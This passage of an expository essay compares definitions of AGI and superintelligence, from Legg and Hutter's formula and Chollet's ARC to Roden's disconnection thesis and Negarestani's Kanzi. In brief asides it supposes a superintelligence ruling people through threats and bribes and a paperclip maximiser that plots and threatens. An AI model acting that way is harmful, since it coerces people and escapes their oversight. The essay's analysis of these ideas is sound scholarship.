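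The obvious reply is to choose a sensible machine. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, before the proof appeared, in answer to an earlier version of the objection. They chose a programming language with only eight basic symbols, wrote random programs in it, and tested a few learning algorithms in the environments these programs produced. In the longest trials, of 100,000 rounds, the algorithms ranked in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and a practical approximation of AIXI scored highest. Small changes to the machine, such as adding symbols or changing the order of outputs, did not qualitatively change the results.

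Legg and Veness admit that one machine provides only one data point. It is still useful because it shows that a ranking can survive small changes, whereas the proof relies on machines that nobody would choose in good faith. There is still no rule for deciding which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to derive such a rule failed mathematically. Another idea is to require that the machine have a short interpreter on some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

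Others question the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Without the razor, there is no reason to prefer weights of $2^{-K}$ to some other set of weights. The reference machine and the razor together determine how much each task counts, which other definitions leave to a committee.

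The other well-known difficulty is that nobody can calculate the score, because $K$ is not computable. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever without any sign that they will. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition does not also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though they can check for only some of them. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed every one.

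This problem is easier to work around. Instead of calculating $K$, Legg and Veness generate programs at random. Longer programs turn up less often, so the sampling gives each program roughly the right weight. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, which removes the ones that never finish. More computing power improves the resulting estimate, but it doesn't help with the choice of reference machine.

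### Speed of learning

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by the reward it earns. They accepted that a gigantic table listing the right response to every possible situation would count as highly intelligent, since it would succeed in a huge range of environments. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, drew the opposite conclusion in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), because the table has learned nothing and whoever filled it in did the thinking.

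Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He takes a range of tasks and asks how much skill a system gains in return for what it started with and what it has practised on. Without its weights and technical conditions, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the knowledge a system has before it meets the task, whether from evolution or from its programmers. Experience is what it learns in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations differ from anything the system's priors and experience have prepared it for.

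Two programs could start with the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard, one after ten million practice games and the other after fifty. Chollet's measure would rate the second far higher, even though they would rank equally in a tournament. The difference would become visible if someone changed the rules. Legg and Hutter similarly argued that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player under new rules, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

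High performance alone cannot show this kind of intelligence, because developers can write the solution into the program or supply so much training data that almost every test question resembles something the system has already seen. A slow learner can therefore get an excellent score, and a tester who knows only the score cannot distinguish it from a fast learner. A fast learner with very little experience may also do badly at first.

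To put the idea into practice, Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC, for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that people and machines start with roughly the same knowledge. Later versions, up to ARC-AGI-3, have become standard tests for new models.

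Even a good puzzle set measures Chollet's ratio only indirectly. The score gives the skill, but the denominator depends on how much a system has practised, and companies rarely publish everything that went into training a model. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles for a system to practise on. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording questions, or replacing them with similar ones, to catch models trained on the test. This detects memorised answers but does not show how much practice went into the others. Chollet's exact formula also measures priors and experience by program length, so it is uncomputable, like $K$.

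The definition is most useful for predicting how a system will cope with tasks nobody has prepared it for. It is less useful for determining which jobs a machine can do today, because an inefficient learner, once trained, does the same work as an efficient one.

### Ranking machines among people

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a much more practical scale. It separates generality from performance and grades performance by the share of people a machine can beat. Except at the two lowest levels and the highest, the comparison is with adults who have the skill in question.

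| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
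| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

Morris and colleagues assign a general system the level whose standard it meets on most mental tasks, and they call a general system at level 5 superintelligence. In 2023 they placed ChatGPT at level 1 for generality, although it already wrote short essays at level 2. METR's summary of the scheme likewise classes ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI because they fell short of the median skilled person in most fields.

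Percentiles make the scale easy to understand, but a system's rating depends on what counts as "most" tasks. A system might score at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 30th on the other 40%. If "most" means more than half, the system is an expert AGI, at level 3. If it means 80%, the system is only at level 1. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the test, what proportion a system must master, and whether some tasks should be compulsory. They propose that researchers build a benchmark and keep adding to it.

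Percentiles also cannot distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A machine that narrowly beats the best living mathematician and one that proves in an hour what all mathematicians together could not prove in a century would both rank above 100% of people. Separating grades of superintelligence would require a different unit.

### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its tasks for measuring this on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological theory behind most of the intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals.

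The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people tend to do well or badly together. Psychologists have used it for more than a century to build a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out one standard list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and bodily coordination, and derive ten abilities from the rest. Each of the ten contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100.

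| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a 14-day trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
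| Long-term memory storage | recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These are the only official scores. As of August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* listed no model later than GPT-5. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to game than a fixed exam, but two graders may reach different totals.

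Aguilera Briones sees a strength in the borrowed theory because psychologists settled its list of abilities before the argument over AGI began. A company therefore cannot drop abilities on which its model does badly without openly revising the list. However, the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines are recent choices. The definition also covers many abilities but does not require a system to apply any of them in new conditions, which is what Chollet cares about.

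Equal weighting makes speed count as much as long-term memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. The system still earns 9 points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions should be called a general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects to averaging because outstanding performance in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another.

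Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also warn about workarounds that conceal a gap. A model that cannot store memories can reread a very long transcript each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. Both workarounds help, but rereading becomes slow and expensive, and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

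The geometric mean is a stricter average. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces the total to zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide every improvement between them.

The number of categories matters as much as the weights. The standard list in psychology treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Hendrycks and his co-authors count them as two, so memory of this kind makes up a fifth of the total. If they had counted them as one and given all nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. That four-point difference is small compared with the gap between the two models, and it does not change the conclusion that GPT-5 was a large advance with a serious weakness.

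Legg and Hutter had a more basic doubt in 2007, about whether a theory of differences between people applies to machines at all. Tests designed for people rely on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a collection of tricks for answering test questions, but a computer program might be only that. GPT-5's profile partly supports this doubt. A person with perfect marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories would be a rare medical case, so a psychologist can infer a good deal about someone's other abilities from a few tests. With a machine, the tester has to check each ability separately. The ten abilities still work as a checklist of what people can do, even if they do not describe how a machine's abilities are related.

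The pass mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. *A Definition of AGI* defines 100% as mastery of every ability on the list, which goes well beyond having a college degree. Many graduates would fall short and, on a strict reading of the score, would not count as generally intelligent.

### Work that people are paid for

Definitions based on work do not require a theory of the mind. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* (2005). To pass, AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. Nilsson hoped engineers would reach this goal with general systems that people could teach to do a job, as they would an apprentice, rather than with thousands of special-purpose programs.

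OpenAI's 2018 charter, as METR quotes it, similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is harder to meet than Nilsson's, which requires only acceptable work, and "highly autonomous" excludes tools that need constant human supervision. METR's own working definition covers only non-physical work, but requires systems to produce expert-quality work and carry out projects that last for months.

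Jobs have an advantage over exam questions because employers already pay for the results and care whether they are any good. But the list of jobs changes. Suppose an economy has 100 equally paid jobs and machines learn to do 60 of them. On the original list, the score is 60%. If the displaced workers then move into 60 new jobs that machines cannot do, the score on the current list of human jobs is zero, although the machines are as capable as before. The value of work changes too, since a task that machines perform for pennies soon accounts for little of the economy. Anyone who uses such a test has to specify which year's jobs count and at what prices.

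Profit is an even worse measure of AGI. A reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at $100 billion in profits, but Hendrycks and his co-authors object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They distinguish AGI from "replacement AI", which does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A machine could score 100% on their ten abilities and still be too expensive to use, or unable to do physical work such as repairing a roof.

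### From the median human to large organisations and beyond

In June 2026 Legg and Hutter, both now at Google DeepMind, returned to their old formula with twelve colleagues. Their paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), uses it to place AGI and superintelligence on one continuous scale with a theoretical upper end.

They define AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most mental tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things already, because existing models are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually every task that people care about. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts spending ten years on a single problem. A superintelligence would reliably do better in no more than about a tenth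 of the time. For a group of 30,000, that means surpassing 300,000 years of expert work in about one year.

The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a machine superintelligent when adding a large team of people to it would no longer improve its results. They rejected this partly because readers might wrongly infer that people would be obsolete. Someone would still have to decide which results are worth having.

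This definition is much stricter than Bostrom's. A machine could meet his and still be less capable than a whole research community. Genewein and colleagues place such machines between AGI and superintelligence but do not name that level. Nobody could run their comparison as an experiment, and they do not calculate a Legg–Hutter score for any system. They use the formula to support the idea that intelligence extends well past the human level without a natural break.

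Universal AI, their name for AIXI and the limit it represents, is at the far end. AIXI is not computable, so no real machine can reach this limit, but better and better machines could approach it. The theory has other gaps besides the choice of reference machine. It places AIXI outside the world it acts in, because no computable environment can contain an uncomputable agent. For the same reason, the original theory cannot include a second AIXI in that world. Later researchers have extended the theory to address both problems. Even an agent at the ideal limit would not be all-powerful, because the speed of light would still constrain it and some problems have no feasible solution.

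Genewein and colleagues then ask how AI might get from one grade to the next, beginning with computing power. They estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would bring a ten-billionfold increase. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a given job to fall at least fourfold each year, so a task that costs a billion dollars to compute today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years.

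They describe four pathways to superintelligence, and several could operate at once.

Scaling means enlarging models, training data and computing power. It is the only pathway with enough past data to support a forecast, but the forecast is for computing power rather than directly for ability. If each equal step in ability required ten times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth would produce only one step a year. High-quality human text may also run out later this decade. Training on model-generated text can make later models worse, although an AGI-level system might produce better material through simulations and its own experience.

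A change of paradigm would replace or greatly alter the present method of training a large network to predict text and then refining it with rewards. Today's models still struggle to learn continually, handle very long tasks and plan robustly. A new method might fix those weaknesses, but nobody can say when one will appear or what obstacles it would bring.

Superintelligence might also arise from a group of AGIs, none of which is superintelligent alone. Members that are copies of one program could directly share what they learn. The group might resemble one tightly coordinated organisation or a market of specialists. Running more copies does not make any of them more intelligent. Researchers understand little about how abilities emerge in large groups of interacting programs, so organising the copies well is a separate research problem.

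The last pathway, recursive improvement, is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues think it could lead to explosive growth, fade out quickly, or do anything in between, and they note that there is no comparable historical case on which to base a forecast. Like Ord, they expect growth to slow eventually, but they do not know at what point.

The main friction on all these routes is that research gets harder as it advances, as Thorstad stressed. Progress speeds up only if the amount of effective research grows faster than the effort needed to keep progress steady, and the difference between the two growth rates may be small. Suppose that AI triples the amount of effective research every year. If the effort needed grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, progress is about six times as fast after ten years. If it grows by a factor of 3.5, progress slows to about a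 fifth of its original speed over the same period. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody can measure the difference reliably in the early stages, and that either rate may change over time.

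## Roden's test of independence from human society

David Roden considers a being posthuman if technology has enabled it to leave the network of people, tools and institutions on which it or its ancestors depended. He calls this departure disconnection. Unlike every scale described so far, his test does not compare a machine's abilities with people's. The runaway growth in intelligence that Vinge expected is one way disconnection might happen, but Roden thinks there could be many others.

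Roden changed his mind about what the test should measure. In a 2011 abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, "disconnection" meant that posthuman minds and values might be inaccessible to us. By the time he published *The Disconnection Thesis*, it meant independence from human society, which leaves open whether posthumans would be strange at all. He kept that meaning in his 2014 book, *Posthuman Life*, then reworded it in 2018 in a way that changes the test's result in some cases.

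### The Wide Human

Roden calls the network of people, languages, legal codes, cities, computer systems and domestic animals the "Wide Human". A financial market needs people much as an animal needs its vital organs. People also depend on the network. Nobody is born able to multiply large numbers, and those who can do it rely on written numerals and on routines such as long division that earlier people invented.

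He argues that this dependence is as old as the species. Dairy farming gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk, so early farmers unintentionally altered the bodies of their descendants. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon similarly proposes that, in the evolution of language, early symbols created a social world that favoured brains good at learning them. If tools and customs helped to make human beings, it would be arbitrary to leave them out when asking what might come after humans.

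Something is a wide human as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to the network to some degree. Members of *Homo sapiens* are also "narrow" humans, while a toothbrush is only a wide human.

Roden then defines descent so that it can run through machines. A wide human descendant is the result of a technically mediated process whose cause was either

- (A) a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or mixed, or
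- (B) another wide human descendant.

Clause A starts the chain of descent, and clause B can extend it any number of times. If a laboratory trains a program, that program designs a second one unaided, and the second designs a third, all three are wide human descendants, even if no human understands the third.

Descent alone makes nothing posthuman, since each new telephone is a wide human descendant too. A descendant is posthuman if and only if

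1. technical alteration has caused it to stop belonging to the Wide Human, or
2. it is a wide descendant of a being that did so.

The second clause covers later generations, because a machine built by runaway machines has never belonged to the human network and so can't have stopped belonging to it. But the clause also makes their posthuman status permanent. If that machine's successors joined human society, took jobs and drew electricity from human power stations, they would still be posthuman by ancestry. The 2018 wording seems to handle this better, because Roden asks there whether the being "now acts outside" the Wide Human.

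Roden also restricts disconnection to agents. Otherwise, every ruin and discarded phone would become posthuman when it lost its human function. An agent needs only some degree of what he calls functional autonomy, the ability to maintain itself and to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Arthritis lowers a person's functional autonomy, and getting fitter raises it.

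### Three definitions he rejects

The obvious alternative is to define posthumans as lacking some property that every human must have. Roden concedes that such an essence would make the ethics easier. If humans are necessarily moral persons who can deliberate, then any change that destroys the ability to deliberate makes a being no longer human, and we know in advance what would be lost.

Roden objects that essences explain nothing in the sciences. Natural selection works on differences between particular organisms, and new species appear without a template. Following the philosopher Manuel DeLanda, he treats a species as one large, scattered individual and the Wide Human as another. Becoming posthuman then means ceasing to be part of the Wide Human, as a province might secede from a country. Kasper Raus, reviewing *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found this persuasive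 and agreed that critics are wrong to assume that only essential differences between kinds can matter. In 2018 Roden argued that if there is a human essence, nobody knows what it is, so a definition should do without it. This practical argument is easier to accept than his metaphysics.

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as healthspan (the length of time someone stays healthy), far beyond the present human range. Roden objects that this definition ties the posthuman to improvement. Our descendants might lose some of our capacities and gain others for which we have no concepts. He imagines people who share a rich but wordless medium of thought, let language fall out of use, and so lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. His other example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a technically powerful collective that suppresses its members'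 personal agency.

These examples are weaker objections to Bostrom's definition than Roden suggests. Bostrom requires one greatly enhanced capacity and doesn't rule out losses elsewhere, so the Borg might well qualify. The main difference is that Bostrom would count someone who stays healthy for 300 years as posthuman even if they still lived in human society, and Roden would not. Bostrom's definition suits his essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, which is about what a person might want to become.

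The bioethicist Nicholas Agar shares Roden's distrust of essences. He borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's definition of a species as a population whose members breed with one another and not with outsiders. For Agar, posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement put a reproductive barrier between the enhanced and everyone else. Roden answers that laboratories can already move genes across species boundaries, and that if this became routine the barriers would matter much less. Worse, Mayr's concept doesn't apply to anything that reproduces asexually, so it can't classify an artificial intelligence. Roden keeps Agar's picture of one population splitting off from another, but his criterion is dependence on human society rather than interbreeding.

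### Toothbrushes, pigs and superintelligences

In Roden's terms, a toothbrush in a bathroom is a "wide human" because it serves a function in human society. If its owner abandons it on a beach, it loses that function but does not become posthuman, because it was never an agent.

A farm pig is also a wide human. If it gets through a broken fence and survives in the woods, it acts outside the network, but not because of technical alteration. If engineers had changed its genes to resist cold and disease, and it survived for that reason, it would seem to meet every condition. So would a modified bacterium that leaks from a laboratory and thrives in the soil, though hardly anyone would call the bacterium posthuman. Roden describes his broader position as the claim that there could be "powerful nonhuman agents" of technological origin. "Powerful" would exclude the bacterium, but that word isn't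 in his definition of disconnection.

Roden said the AI of his day had not disconnected, because people had to build and maintain it and other human artefacts had to power it. Language models have since become vastly more capable, but they still depend on people in these ways. Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a useful test case. *Autoreflection* (2026) recounts how news coverage announced the arrival of AGI, then within days reported that people could operate accounts while posing as agents. It cites an analysis by Ning Li that traced many of the site's manifestos and cult leaders to humans but also found real autonomous activity. Even an agent that chooses its own words falls well short of disconnection, because it runs on computers that people pay for, supply with electricity and repair.

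Posthumanist writers on language models have mostly pursued questions other than Roden's. In *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024) start from the linguist Emily Bender's criticism of the models and object that it is too centred on humans. *Humanism strikes back?*, a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, comes closer to Roden's concern. It distinguishes technical development that people don't supervise from the other kinds of agency that posthumanists find in matter, and warns that posthumanists who blur the two may end up promoting human-centred technology. Roden's *Curriculum Vitae*, with entries up to 2023, lists no title on language models. His test would add to this literature the question of who would keep a machine running if people stopped maintaining it.

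A superintelligence that outperforms any organisation of experts is still a wide human, like the toothbrush, if it does whatever its operators ask and sits in a data centre that people power and repair. If it could also run its own mines and power stations but stayed and obeyed, Roden's two wordings would lead to different conclusions. In the original paper, a thing belongs to the Wide Human only while it depends on the Wide Human, which suggests that this machine has already left. Roden's 2018 test is whether a thing acts outside the network and has acquired purposes that humans did not set, and by that test the machine has not left.

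At the other extreme is a hypothetical desert robot with the intelligence of an insect. Engineers gave it the ability to run on sunlight, mine its own ore, repair itself and build copies of itself, then lost track of it. A child would outperform it at any intellectual task, but it is posthuman on both wordings. Roden thinks beings with less than human capacities are unlikely to disconnect, but he doesn't rule it out. So a machine can be superintelligent or posthuman without being both.

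| Case | Roden | Bostrom | Agar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who stays healthy for 300 years, keeps a job and can have children with anyone | no | yes | no |
| Radically enhanced people who work alongside everyone else but can't have children with them | no | yes, if one central capacity goes far enough | yes |
| An obedient superintelligence that people power and repair | no | yes | does not apply |
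| The desert robot | yes | no, unless durability counts as healthspan | does not apply |

Disconnection is also a poor measure of danger. By the original test, a superintelligence that ruled people by threats and bribes but still needed their engineers would remain inside the Wide Human, while the desert robot might be harmless.

### How much independence, and whose?

No living thing is independent of everything. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on technology that assists people socially, observes that what designers call independence already depends on dense and mostly invisible networks of human and nonhuman support. Roden can reply that he means independence from the human network, not from things like sunlight. But his definition doesn't settle whether relying on what people left behind counts as relying on people. For example, a machine might maintain itself with copper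 from abandoned cities, or have learned all its skills from human books.

Roden accepts that disconnection can be gradual and partial, like the formation of species. Some beings that think without language might keep a vestigial ability to talk to us. Vague boundaries do no great harm in biology, and they need not do any here, as long as nobody expects the "if and only if" in the definition to settle borderline cases.

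Rick Searle raises a more basic objection in *The King of Weird Futures*. Humans have always remade themselves with tools, so he asks why the next stage should be called "post" human. He also doubts that radical change would come from separation. Species in the Galápagos diverged because they were isolated on islands, but technology now develops everywhere at once, and the Wide Human has the resources to turn a novelty into a transformation. Something unrecognisable is therefore more likely to develop inside the network than in an enclave outside it.

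Roden says that disconnection from human society implies nothing about a being's inner nature. This seems right, and it limits the test's usefulness. Roden first worried that our technology might produce forms of life "significantly alien" to ours, but disconnection doesn't guarantee that. A robot living independently in a desert may be no stranger than a beetle. An alien civilisation could also develop without disconnection, among beings who still shared our power grid.

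Roden has even more trouble with the word "agent". Some philosophers reserve it for persons who can answer to a community for their actions. On that view, posthumans would have to be social and probably use language, which rules out most of the possibilities that interest Roden. His own looser notion of an agent includes bacteria. Raus adds that an agent need not be a moral agent, and that Roden's account of morality emphasizes reflection and deliberation at the expense of motive and feeling.

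In 2018 Roden took the difficulty further. He imagined a "hyperplastic" agent, which could change its own body in as fine detail as it liked without losing the ability to do so. If mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other, the agent could never work out what it would believe or want after its next alteration. Talk of beliefs and desires would then be useless to it, and would not help us understand it either. We might not recognise it as an agent at all. Even self-maintenance would not be a safe criterion, because the agent has no fixed form to maintain. Roden concluded that his thesis offers no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. He had already written that the thesis "codifies current levels of ignorance" in *Letters from the Ocean Terminus* (2016), a piece that mixes theory with fiction.

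It is good that Roden admits this, but the admission means his test can't decide the cases that matter most to him. The test works better for ordinary machines, because we can ask who mines their metal and who changes their fuses.

### The impasse

Roden wanted the definition for an ethical purpose. If our technology may produce posthumans, we appear to have a duty to assess what we are doing, since they might be wonderful or wipe us out. He calls this policy accounting. Yet posthumans might differ from us so much that we couldn't judge their lives. A being with no sense of itself as a continuing subject might not experience its life as going well or badly, and liberal ethics, which values the freedom to form and pursue a conception of the good, would not apply to it. The other policy, discounting, considers only the effects on humans and modestly enhanced humans. Roden thinks discounting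 is irresponsible, which leads to the posthuman impasse, in which we must assess posthumans but can't.

His way out has three steps.

1. We have an interest in assessing the posthumans that our technology may produce.
2. We can assess them only once some exist.
3. So we have an interest in bringing posthumans about, or in becoming posthuman ourselves.

The second step rests on the claim that a disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could predict the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Roden argues that a simulation good enough to predict a disconnection would be powerful enough to cause one. The prospects for understanding posthumans would improve after a disconnection, because without a human essence there is no fixed limit to what humans could come to understand. The technology that made posthumans might also make interpreters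 who could think in both human and posthuman ways. In the 2011 abstract, he went further and preferred becoming posthuman to watching, because those who changed themselves might have some say in the outcome.

A natural objection is that disconnection could go terribly wrong, so the burden of proof lies with those who want it, and Roden accepts that they can't meet it beforehand. He replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-run effects would forbid nearly everything, including the decision to give technology up. A sensible rule would require some evidence of harm before anyone acts on it, but that evidence won't exist until a disconnection is within reach. Nobody watching Boole and Frege develop formal logic in the nineteenth century could have foreseen the computer industry. Even cautious people must therefore get close enough to disconnection to see which technologies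 are dangerous.

The conclusion that we have reason to create posthumans in order to assess them follows only in a very weak sense. We do have an interest in knowing what posthumans would be like, but we also have an interest in knowing how an engineered virus would spread through a city, and that is not reason enough, on balance, to release it. The duty to assess posthumans arises because we might create them, so it is a duty to assess them before creating them.

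Roden's reply to the precautionary objection is also too weak for his purposes. If evidence appears when a disconnection is within reach, cautious people have a reason to go that far, but not yet to go further. We would also learn little about other disconnections from the first, since Roden insists that they could come from technologies with little in common and produce very different beings, and if the first went badly, there might be nobody left to use what was learned.

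His second step is also too strong. Even if no one can foresee what a new kind of mind would value, an engineer could work out whether a self-copying machine would need the same land and water as people, and for most people that would be a large part of the assessment.

Raus points to a better argument in the book. Precaution presupposes that somebody controls the process, and Roden contends that nobody does, because techniques spread between fields and multiply in ways no one foresees. We might notice the transition to posthumans only after it had happened. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to ban the dangerous technologies in time, and just as serious for Roden, since people who can't prevent technology from producing posthumans can't ensure that it produces good ones either. Raus is surprised that the book ends so optimistically. Searle finds no guidance in it on existential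 risks, which could end posthuman futures along with human ones, and fears that the first posthumans will emerge from military or corporate competition, where most of the money is.

By 2018 Roden no longer presented the impasse as solved. He argued that if we can evaluate posthumans only by producing them, then deciding to evaluate them already means deciding to produce them. He added that no government could deliberate properly about this choice, because disconnection might change who is entitled to a say in it.

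## Philosophers who reject the picture of a superior mind

Roden allowed that a posthuman might have no language and no beliefs. The philosopher Reza Negarestani thinks such a being could not be a general intelligence, however much it could do, because minds need a shared language in which they answer to one another. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, by contrast, finds cognition in bacteria, trees and trading software, and denies that it ever belonged to single minds. If either is right, superintelligence can't simply be a greater amount of the intelligence a clever person has.

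### Intelligence as answering for one's reasons

In *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani (2018) treats the history of philosophy as a long programme for building artificial general intelligence. "Spirit" translates Hegel's *Geist*, which Negarestani reads as a mind made up of many agents.

In a conversation at the book's launch, Negarestani and his editor, Mackay, discuss three levels that people tend to confuse. Intelligent behaviour, such as recognising patterns or solving a maze, is common in nature, and algorithms can reproduce it. A mind organises such abilities so that the world makes sense to it. Intelligence proper decides what to think and what to do with a mind, including how to revise the mind's own aims. Most tests of AGI measure only intelligent behaviour. Negarestani dismisses coffee-making as a goal for AI and asks why an AGI would want to make coffee that tastes good to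 humans.

He still uses people as a partial model. He thinks a machine should have whatever any mind must have, but need not share the features humans have only because of our particular senses or history. To tell these apart, he imagines a machine and adds one ability at a time.

### Kanzi's education

The machine is called Kanzi. In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a sympathetic review, Moynihan (2019) traces the name to a real bonobo that learned an artificial language and once asked for a stick and a marshmallow beside a fire. The idea of bringing up a machine like a child comes from Alan Turing, and Negarestani supplies a curriculum for it.

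At first Kanzi has sensors and a few built-in preferences, such as self-preservation, but no concepts. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) describes the first scene Kanzi encounters, which Negarestani borrows from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Something grey and fuzzy comes out from behind something else, approaches a black shape and makes a noise. Kanzi can track where these things are and remember what came before, so it can react to them. It can't think that the grey thing is a monkey, or that it might be wrong about that.

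Kanzi then gets a device for making sounds and joins two machines, Sue and Matata, that already think and talk. They make a certain sound when the grey thing goes behind the black one, and Kanzi learns to match the sound to what it senses. Sometimes their reports contradict its own impressions. To make sense of that, Kanzi has to separate how things seem from how they are. Negarestani thinks a machine with only its own impressions would never learn the difference.

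A language needs more than labels. An animal's alarm call goes with predators in general and doesn't specify which predator or where it is. Kanzi's continuous noise has to break up into separate sounds that Kanzi can recombine, so that one can stand for the kind of predator and another for the place. Then Kanzi can report that the grey thing was over there and is now beside the slab.

The step from symbols to concepts follows the philosopher Robert Brandom. To grasp "red" is to know what follows from calling something red, for instance that it is coloured and that it isn't green. Suppose Kanzi calls a thing red and Sue objects that there is blue mixed in. If Kanzi accepts the correction, it must call the thing purple, give up some conclusions and draw others. With enough practice at making claims, hearing objections and giving reasons, it can correct anything it holds, including its own aims.

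Moynihan emphasizes words like "must" and "ought" most, and these come at the base of the curriculum. A complete record of how Kanzi has used a word would not contain the rule for using it correctly, because the rule also covers cases that never happen and some of the recorded uses may have been mistakes. A machine that only continued the record could not tell its mistakes from its successes.

The story describes one way to bring up a mind, but showing that there is no other way is much harder. Sue and Matata complicate Negarestani's case because they can reason from the start. If every reasoner needs a community of reasoners, someone has to explain how the first community came about.

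He also argues against the view that general intelligence is just very good prediction from past regularities. As David Hume pointed out, nothing guarantees that past regularities will continue, and Negarestani concludes that prediction from experience can't be enough for general intelligence. This is one of his weaker arguments, because Hume's problem is about whether anyone can justify such predictions, and people predict very well without having solved it. Language models complicate the matter further. They first learned by predicting text, which he thought insufficient, but the text was public language, which he thought essential. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he says little about deep learning, the technique behind these models.

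### Would it really want paperclips?

The best-known story about a dangerous superintelligence is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Negarestani answers that such a machine would need to plan, improve itself, persuade, threaten and plot, and Le quotes his claim that all of this presupposes self-knowledge. In his view, self-knowledge requires concepts, and anything that has concepts can see what counts for and against a claim, so it can also ask whether paperclips are worth having. Its ideals "will necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason".

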